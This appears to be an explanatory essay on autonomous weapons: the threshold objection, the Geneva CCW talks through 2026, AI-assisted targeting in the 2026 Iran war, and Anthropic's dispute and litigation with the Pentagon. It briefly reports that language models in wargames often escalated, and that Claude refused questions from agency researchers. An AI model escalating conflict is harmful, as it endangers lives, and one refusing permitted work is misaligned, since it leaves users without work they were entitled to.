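In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead governments to begin more military operations but make each one less likely to escalate. The number of wars depends on both effects. Ten operations, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a war, produce one war on average, and so do 25 operations with a one in 25 chance. If drones raise the number of operations from ten to 25 but only halve the chance of escalation, the average rises to 1.25 wars. Wargames can suggest the direction of each effect, but not these real-world rates.

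The officers who showed restraint in these games had lost a machine. A state has no similar reason to hold back when a drone kills its people. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops, more than a hundred of whom suffered brain injuries. The result also may not apply to decisions that people hand over to software, since language models playing similar wargames have often escalated.

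### The threshold objection to autonomous weapons

The claim that robots would make war too easy predates most of this evidence. In *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), the philosopher Peter Asaro described the fear that leaders could take an unwilling nation into war if they no longer had to send its citizens to fight. The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force is often called the threshold objection. Drones already keep pilots out of danger, but they need crews and radio links. Weapons that choose their own targets could let a small staff run an attack that now requires thousands of people.

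A government planning an unjust war needs soldiers who will take part, and some may refuse, as Jeff McMahan thinks they should. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would also remove this check, which has little to do with casualties. If a few technicians can launch the invasion, fewer people can refuse.

Heather Roff turned the objection into an argument about proportionality in the law on going to war. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015), she argued that a state deciding whether to fight must consider the wider effects of its chosen weapons, including arms races and the danger of future wars. Even a war against an aggressor could then be disproportionate if the defending state used autonomous weapons. This is hard for a country under invasion to accept, because its decision may add little to an arms race that others are already in, and it could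 lose the war without the weapons.

Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo reject this line of argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Jus ad Bellum* (2022). They point out that judging whether a war is proportionate means forecasting all its good and bad effects, which is extremely difficult even without adding the influence of one kind of weapon. They also think critics confuse the precision of a weapon with the proportionality of a war. A war can be proportionate or disproportionate whether it is fought with perfectly accurate drones or inaccurate guns.

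Blanchard and Taddeo's best point concerns last resort, the moral principle that a state should try every reasonable alternative before it fights. A leader with autonomous weapons has the same duty to negotiate as a leader without them. A leader who attacks sooner because of the weapons violates the principle, but the weapons have not changed what it requires. Blanchard and Taddeo conclude that principles about going to war are the wrong tools for judging these weapons, but they do not conclude that the weapons are acceptable.

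An autonomous weapon does not violate the principle of last resort merely by being cheap to use, but such weapons may still make wars more frequent. Similarly, a law against burglary binds equally whether or not people lock their doors, but there may be more burglaries when they don't. In *Jus in Bello and Jus ad Bellum Arguments against Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2017), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso treats the danger to peace as separate from the familiar arguments about whether a machine can obey the conduct rules, so an answer to one does not settle the other.

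A more serious difficulty is that the objection seems to apply to body armour and field hospitals too, which also make war less deadly for the side that has them and which hardly anyone wants to ban. Fazal's work on military medicine provides part of the answer. She told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that armies historically had about three wounded soldiers for each one killed, whereas ten Americans came home from Iraq wounded or disabled for each who died. Medicine saved their lives, but it left the government with large bills for their care. A machine that replaces a soldier removes the death, the injury and the pension, so it could reduce the human and financial burden of war much more than a better hospital does.

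The objection is also incomplete without a distinction between wars. Lowering the cost of force might make it easier to stop a massacre or defend an ally, and a credible threat to do so could prevent some wars. Amy Zegart argued in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018) that drones could make threats more believable because carrying them out costs so little. Aggressors have this advantage too, so whether lower-cost force does more harm than good depends on who has it and what restrains them.

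A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore be a poor substitute for limits on going to war. Governments could still attack at little risk to themselves with piloted aircraft, missiles and remotely operated drones. The treaty under discussion in Geneva would mainly govern which autonomous weapons armies may use and how, so it would do little to discourage governments from attacking. Sanctions on aggressors and a requirement for a parliament's approval would discourage attacks with any weapon, although Congress's 2001 authorisation shows that approval with no expiry date barely restrains a government.

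## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. These talks are the main attempt to control the technology by treaty, and they deal almost entirely with how armies may use it once a war has begun. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed to continue for two more years, but they did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

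### From the Human Rights Council to a weapons treaty

The UN debate began in the Human Rights Council, for which Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, investigated unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, considered what autonomous weapons would mean for the protection of life in peacetime as well as in war. He also feared that governments would go to war more readily if machines took the risks.

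Later that year the parties to the CCW took up the subject. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, has met every year since. The CCW seemed a natural choice because it already had protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the main military powers belonged to it. But it applies only to armed conflict, and it works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its preamble opens with the duty under the UN Charter not to use force against other states, but none of its protocols contains a weapons rule based on that duty.

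Chengeta and Manyatera (2026), in *Examining the jus ad bellum – jus in bello-human rights law dichotomy*, argue that the choice of forum also decided which objections would count. They report that powerful states, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, insisted that the rules on conduct in war should determine whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. When African governments warned that other countries might use the weapons for aggression, that objection fell under the law on going to war, which does not normally ban weapons. In December 2021 several states objected to including human rights law in the expert group's report, because the convention covers only armed conflict.

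Chengeta and Manyatera trace this narrowness to the colonial period. Twelve European countries negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and few African ones took part in the 1949 conference. African governments now have to express their concerns in legal categories drawn up by their former rulers. This history is less one-sided than they suggest, since in the 1970s newly independent states won the dispute over liberation wars. But even then, those states changed which wars the treaty covered and left the two bodies of law separate.

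The General Assembly can discuss the law on going to war and the law on conduct in war together. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, listed a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of these weapons. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and the detailed drafting remained in Geneva.

### How much existing law already forbids

The ICRC thinks that the existing rules on the conduct of war already restrict autonomous weapons severely. In its 2025 position paper, it says that armies mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and with an operator who can intervene. Under those conditions, a commander can foresee fairly well what the weapon might hit.

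Users have to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, so the paper requires them to consider the whole area and period in which it will be active, and any changes they can reasonably foresee.

A weapon that searches a larger area or stays active for longer is likely to encounter more civilian vehicles, which raises the chance of a wrongful match. Suppose it searches for military lorries and wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in a thousand, with each error independent of the others. If ten civilian vehicles pass while it is active, the chance of at least one wrongful match is about 1 per cent. If 200 pass, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The first mission is much easier to defend in law, even though the sensor is equally accurate in both.

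On this reading, existing law may already rule out some weapons altogether, such as a system that goes on learning after activation in ways its user cannot predict. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people goes further than existing law. A soldier can surrender or fall wounded between activation and strike, and a system that matches bodies to a stored profile may not detect this. That is a good reason to expect violations, but some uses might still be lawful, so the ICRC asks for a new rule.

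The ICRC cites as precedents the 1868 ban on certain explosive bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before either weapon was in wide use. These are imperfect precedents because armies did not badly need either weapon, whereas several governments are investing heavily in autonomous drones.

### The elements of September 2026

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", a deliberately vague word that can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The group met for thirty days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. On the last day, 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was uncertain, but the group adopted its text that night.

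*The definition depends on what a weapon can do.* The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In a United Nations transcript of the closing day, In den Bosch explained that a system's purpose or main function does not matter, so a surveillance drone would count if it could also attack by itself. He added that if officers send a weapon against a particular formation that they have identified, they have chosen the targets themselves, but if they give it a category, such as tanks, and it finds its own examples, it is still an autonomous weapon.

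The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the July draft paragraph by paragraph. The main prohibition, in paragraph 32, bars states from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. This applies the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks to a new kind of weapon.

*Other autonomous weapons remain legal under conditions.* The final text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people should exercise them. The July draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and required states to test them in realistic and varied conditions. Other paragraphs cover legal reviews of new weapons and responsibility for what they do. In 2023, the same expert group agreed that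 states should, when necessary, limit a system's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

Governments disagree about how much human control the text requires. Türkiye stated on the closing day that it does not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, an officer who chooses an area and a type of target in the morning could perhaps let the weapon find and attack such targets there until evening.

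Türkiye also denied that the text creates any new obligations. In its view, the word "must" refers only to duties that each state already has, and since Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it has fewer of these duties than most states. It accepted the elements on that understanding.

The text also became weaker before its adoption. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint, at a preparatory meeting the following week, that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check military targets selected by AI before a strike.

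The July draft already lacked two other restrictions: a ban on weapons that target people, and a rule in previous versions that limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In its working paper, the ICRC illustrates the second omission with a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but may be carrying civilians again when an autonomous weapon finds it, whereas a warship's status does not change in this way. The ICRC proposed wording to restore both restrictions, but called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations without them.

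### No element on going to war

Every group of elements that In den Bosch presented concerns what an autonomous weapon is, or how states should design, test, use and take responsibility for one. None limits the decision to use force or requires a state to consider whether a weapon makes war more likely, so the text does not address the threshold objection.

Some elements might reduce the risk of accidental war. Better testing makes a weapon less likely to mistake a neighbour's airliner for a bomber, and controls that let an operator cancel an attack could stop a mistake from spreading. But the December draft linked its definition, in brackets, to the scope of the CCW, which is armed conflict. The rules on use might therefore not apply until the mistaken shot that started a war. Rules on testing are more useful for preventing such a war because states have to follow them in peacetime.

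### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Russia's war in Ukraine was in its fifth year, and a war against Iran had begun earlier in 2026.

Most governments wanted negotiations on binding rules. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, 163 states voted in favour. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution but voted against this one, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.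 The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, although some news reports describe the October vote as the Assembly's own decision.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations and finishing them within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also called for a one-year mandate. The United States had suggested five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

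Russia was the most obstructive country at the talks. On the first day it blocked the adoption of an agenda by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. It later demanded many changes to the final document. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, accused the Russian delegation of deliberately wasting time and said the American delegation was looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

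In September, Russia had said that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Yet it called the CCW the best place to discuss them and opposed moving the subject elsewhere. This combination makes sense for a government that wants to prevent new rules, because it can veto them in the CCW.

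Israel has long argued in these talks that existing law is enough, and its October vote fit that position. Several American allies took a similar view. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, so Russia and the United States were less isolated than the October vote suggests. China's position is less clear. It abstained in October, but RBC-Ukraine also lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

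The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

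Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said a treaty remains possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports, and urged governments to act on the call by 163 states. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

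Both reactions are reasonable. The group's task has changed from formulating elements to developing an instrument, which is some progress. But the states that prevented a binding mandate in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

### Whether existing IHL is enough

In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, an article in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, Dear and Pacholska see no need for new rules or guiding principles on autonomous weapons or decision-support systems. They argue that conduct rules apply to any technology and that people remain responsible when they delegate the use of force to machines. They want the UN to discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and the law on going to war.

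The September text gives them a good argument. If Türkiye is right that it only restates existing duties, more than a decade of talks has produced a summary of the law. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a summary is useful when governments read the law differently. Austria warned that separate national interpretations could undermine it. In the hypothetical search for military lorries, the law does not state whether an 18 per cent chance of a wrongful match is acceptable, and two armies could reach different answers in good faith.

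Even so, the case for a new treaty is much stronger if it includes the missing restrictions. A ban on targeting people and the limit to objects that are military by nature would both clearly add to existing law. The limit on objects might also be easier to enforce. In past wars, fear of retaliation deterred violations best where each side could recognise the other's. An army hit by a drone can seldom tell whether a person approved the strike, but it can tell whether the drone hit a radar or a bus. The attacker could still claim that a person had chosen the bus, so enforcement would be imperfect.

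Dear and Pacholska's alternative has its own problem, because the Charter's ban on force is as technology-neutral as the conduct rules. It forbids aggression with any weapon, so if neutrality makes new conduct rules unnecessary, it should make new rules on going to war unnecessary too. They could reply that armies have manuals, lawyers and courts-martial for applying IHL to a new weapon, while very little restrains a powerful government that decides to attack. This is a better argument, but it concerns enforcement, and a UN discussion would not remove Russia's and the United States' vetoes in the Security Council.

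Work on the conduct of war takes little time away from work on limits on going to war. The expert group met formally for only ten days a year, and ending it would not by itself start talks on aggression. Like Dear and Pacholska, Russia considers international humanitarian law sufficient, but it has not proposed that the UN discuss limits on going to war instead.

### Whether the forum is too narrow

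Chengeta and Manyatera share the concern about going to war but draw the opposite conclusion. They think the international community needs broader rules, and that a body devoted to international humanitarian law may be the wrong place to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. They ask whether some of these weapons should be illegal because they make it easier for one state to violate another's territory or for one people to dominate another.

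Such a ban has no obvious limit, since long-range missiles and aircraft carriers also make it easier to attack other countries. If it bound both sides equally, it would also take the weapon away from the victim of an invasion. Applying it only to aggressors would add little to the UN Charter's existing ban on aggression, and Russia would claim to be the victim, as it would if any other rule of war bound only aggressors.

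Their case for human rights law is stronger. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that this law applies in peacetime and that police forces are likely to use autonomous weapons too. The ICRC's working paper makes a similar prediction about weapons designed to target people. Outside war, officials may use lethal force only as a last resort, so a system lawful against enemy soldiers could be unlawful against a crowd. A protocol limited to armed conflict would not cover that use.

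If the Human Rights Council took up autonomous weapons again, its work could inform a treaty, but states would have to negotiate the treaty elsewhere. The council has only 47 members and cannot impose a weapons treaty on any state. The General Assembly suspended Russia from it in 2022, and the United States withdrew in 2025.

Britain argued in September that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons suits the task because it keeps the discussion within international humanitarian law, which is the best argument for a narrow forum. Russia and Ukraine can accept the same rule on how to control a drone without agreeing on who started their war. If the draft had also dealt with aggression, Russia would have had another reason to block it, and so, probably, would other governments that want to keep their freedom to use force. All 128 parties agreed on the elements in September, although they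 have very different views on going to war.

But leaving the causes of war out of the talks has not been enough to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. At the November conference, delegations argued about legal force, deadlines and observers, although nobody was asking them to adopt new limits on going to war. The Guardian reported, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons for thirty years. That slightly overstates the failure, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

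States could negotiate in the General Assembly instead, where a majority can start the process without Russia's consent. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, groups of states banned each weapon in a treaty negotiated outside it. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, although it could still influence what other states buy and what companies sell.

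The argument for narrow rules is also weaker outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and Israel already oppose binding conduct rules, so adding provisions on peace and security would not lose their support. It might lose the support of states such as France, Germany and Japan, which have not committed to a treaty but might accept one limited to IHL. Whether a broader treaty would be worth losing these states depends on what the added provisions would do.

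A rule requiring a political leader's approval before any autonomous system fires across a border in peacetime might be worthwhile, though a weapons ban based on who might commit aggression probably would not be. The rule would deal with the start of a war and bind both neighbours equally, without requiring them to agree on which was the aggressor.

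## The 2026 war against Iran and the dispute over limits on military AI

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to lift two limits on the military use of its model, Claude. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, beginning a war that many international lawyers consider illegal. American forces used software that included Claude to help choose targets.

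The two limits covered fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither they nor the text governments were negotiating in Geneva addressed the decision to go to war.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

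That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable", but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

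On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He defended the surveillance exception by arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology: the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He defended the weapons exception mainly on the grounds that current models are too unreliable. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. The weapons exception could therefore lapse as models improve.

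The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides disagreed about who could set the limits. When Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on 27 February, about an hour after Trump's order, he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic's rival OpenAI quickly signed a contract that permitted any lawful use.

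When Trump banned Anthropic, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, so American forces were still using it when they went to war the next day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised on 5 March to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose tools they needed in combat.

### Whether the attack was legal

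The Security Council had not authorised force against Iran, so the attack was lawful only if it was self-defence. Israel and the United States had already made that argument for their attacks in June 2025, when Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders and the United States hit three nuclear sites with bombs and cruise missiles. Washington told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon.

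In February 2026 both governments again presented their attack as defence. Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". A few days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington had struck first because it expected Israel to attack and Iran to respond by hitting American forces.

Two legal arguments support the attack. One is that waiting to act against Iran's missiles and nuclear programme was too dangerous, because a state that waits for a nuclear attack may not survive to respond. The other is that the war had already begun, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025 and supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israeli and American targets. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, made a similar argument about the June 2025 attack, which they treated as a new stage in a continuing war. If the same was true in 2026, neither government needed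 a new armed attack by Iran to justify its own.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, set out the main objection in *Is Israel's Use of Force Against Iran Justified by Self-Defence?* (2025). Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. But even on a generous reading of that rule, Israel would have had to show that Iran had decided to attack it with a nuclear weapon and that striking when it did was the last chance to prevent that attack. Milanovic found no public evidence of such a decision.

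This objection is at least as strong against the 2026 attack. Trump had claimed that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites, and American and Iranian negotiators were still holding talks in the week of the attack. Rubio's explanation weakens the case for the attack further, because the Iranian strike he expected would have been a response to Israel's. If Israel's attack was illegal, the United States could not justify joining it by citing the danger that Iran would defend itself.

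The argument that the 2026 war continued an earlier one would also leave very little of the UN Charter's ban on force between states that have fought before. Fighting had stopped in June 2025, and if eight months of relative calm do not end a war, either side may resume it whenever it likes. Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government, which goes well beyond stopping an attack.

The objections seem much stronger than the defence, at least on the public evidence. No international court has ruled on the question, and the United States can veto any finding by the Security Council. American law did not restrain the decision either. Congress had not authorised the attack, and attempts in both chambers to halt it failed in early March.

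### What is known about AI in the targeting

The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described it in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held just over three months into the war. Maven takes in about 170 sources of intelligence, uses image-recognition software to detect, classify and track objects, and combines the results. Claude has been integrated as its language model. According to Shanahan, American forces now use AI at nearly every step from gathering intelligence to striking a target.

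Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a public talk in May by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that American forces had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, confirmed that his command uses AI but said that people make the final decision on each strike.

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, report that the United States credits these systems with roughly 1,000 targets a day. They add that there were more strikes in the first 100 hours of the war than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State. The two daily figures are compatible if the pace was fastest at the start, or if the systems produced more targets than the aircraft struck.

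Neither figure shows how long anyone spent checking a target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated on the panel that a thousand strikes a day leaves about seventy seconds for each decision. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives about 86 seconds per strike, but both numbers apply only if one person reviews every target in turn. Fifty teams working in parallel would have more than an hour for each target.

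The time available also depends on the kind of target. Planners choose *deliberate* targets, such as a known headquarters, in advance and can study them for weeks. *Dynamic* targets, such as a missile launcher that has just left a tunnel, appear during the fighting, and Shanahan said approving one can take less than ten minutes. In his experience, commanders start to demand more targets after about two weeks, when the prepared list runs low. He would worry most at that point about officers approving whatever the software suggests.

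Some stronger claims are unconfirmed. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, states that American forces were committing war crimes by approving Claude's targets in bulk without real review. Batt works for a group that made the same argument to the court in California. Doing so would violate the duty to take precautions, but the best evidence for such a practice comes from the Israeli army, whose soldiers in Gaza reportedly had as little as 20 seconds to check a name on a list of 37,000. The public does not know how long American officers took to review each target, or what part Claude played in any particular strike.

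Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid's legality was also disputed, and neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have applied to it.

### Civilian deaths and the school at Minab

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, or about 42 a day. Shoker and Dorsey compare the pace of the bombing with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when civilian deaths reportedly averaged 300 a day. These figures do not show that faster targeting kills more civilians, although Iraq was also a ground invasion and the count for Iran may be incomplete. They also do not show that AI saved lives, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the same campaign without it.

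The deadliest known incident happened on the first day, when an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. Fudan University's analysis summarises an Associated Press investigation in which experts said a munition seen in one video hitting a compound metres from the school was probably an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Satellite images suggested that strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard facility had also hit the school, and an American official said anonymously that the United States was "very likely" responsible. No independent organisation had been able to visit the site.

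None of this shows that AI caused the strike. Shanahan thinks it did not, though he stressed that he had few facts and was relying on 36 years' experience. He guesses that the base had been in a target database for years, that the school had since moved into part of the site, and that nobody noticed. He said AI might have prevented the mistake by flagging public maps that showed the school. Feldstein replied that people who must decide quickly tend to accept the information in front of them, whether a person or a machine compiled it.

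If Shanahan is right, the strike may have violated the conduct rules without involving AI. Checking a decade-old entry against a current map is a feasible precaution. A limit on autonomous weapons would have made no difference, because people chose the target.

Staff cuts had made such checks harder. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 employees to nine in 2025, and Hegseth ordered a "ruthless review" of military lawyers during the war. The Pentagon reports that AI tools the centre developed cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an exercise. No one outside the Pentagon has verified this, and Shoker and Dorsey object that faster checks are not necessarily better.

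Responsibility is also harder to assign when two air forces bomb the same country. When Cooper was questioned in the Senate about civilian deaths, he attributed at least a dozen incidents to a partner's munitions, implying Israel's.

Iran's conduct was also poor, and its right to defend itself would not excuse that, since the same rules bind both sides. It attacked hotels in Israel and the Gulf states, gas plants in Qatar, and an Amazon data centre. The data centre is the hardest legal case. If the American military runs targeting software in a commercial data centre, the building may become a military objective, even though banks and hospitals also rely on it.

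### Whether company limits set a low bar

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, argue that company "red lines" set a remarkably low bar. They say the red lines forbid extreme uses, such as weapons with no human involvement, and distract from the decision-support systems that the same companies are helping to build. A company can gain a reputation for responsibility while its model is used to help produce a thousand targets a day.

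Shoker and Dorsey also criticise how companies test models. Most tests measure performance on fixed tasks or look for dangers such as help with biological weapons. These tests do not measure how a tired officer under pressure from superiors uses a model's suggestions. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove, before deployment, that the software, data, people and command together allow real legal judgement.

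The war supports their main point. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, Claude could still have done everything that officials have described it doing in Iran, provided that a person approved each strike. Anthropic's exception did go further than American policy. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two senior reviews, one before a weapon is designed and another before it enters service. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* says that Hegseth's January memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment, but Shanahan still described the directive as the governing rule months later.

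The limit may also matter more in future. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion for 2027, which strongly suggests that it is interested in autonomous weapons. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, told senators that the policy on them "absolutely needs updating".

Like the ICRC's proposals, Shoker and Dorsey's would raise the bar only for the conduct of war.

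### What "lawful" means in the contracts

The restriction in "all lawful purposes" depends on who interprets the law. In The Conversation's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*, Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University argues that the phrase lets the government use AI for anything it considers legal, and that laws and their interpretations change.

The contract's use of "lawful" also leaves open which law applies. Suppose an American officer uses Claude to plan a strike on an Iranian air base with no civilians nearby. If "lawful" refers only to the particular use, the contract permits this, because an air base is a military objective. If it also covers the UN Charter and the war is illegal, then using Claude to plan the strike breaches the contract, as does using it to schedule fuel deliveries for the campaign.

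In practice, the two readings would probably lead to the same result. The government would say that the war is lawful, and American courts usually decline to rule on whether a president may start one. The supplier would also lack evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered, and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. Anthropic therefore had only the military's promise to observe the exceptions and could not check whether it did.

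Other suppliers accepted weaker terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But it gives Google no right to veto "lawful" government decisions. If Google thought a war was illegal, it could argue that this clause did not cover decisions about that war, but it would have to persuade someone other than the Pentagon.

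Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In March he described the exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas".

### The war in the courtroom

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. He later explained that he meant a December 2025 meeting where the company had said the Pentagon would need to call it in real time for permission to depart from one of the exceptions. He also complained in the memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. According to the California order, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

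Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The court also ruled that the first statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", and that Anthropic was not one. The judge noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

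On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority took this to mean no hostile intent is required. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company cannot alter the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had reportedly said a potential operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

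The war helped the government in court. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in September the judges also cited the start of the Iran war to excuse the Pentagon's failure to hear from Anthropic before making the designation.

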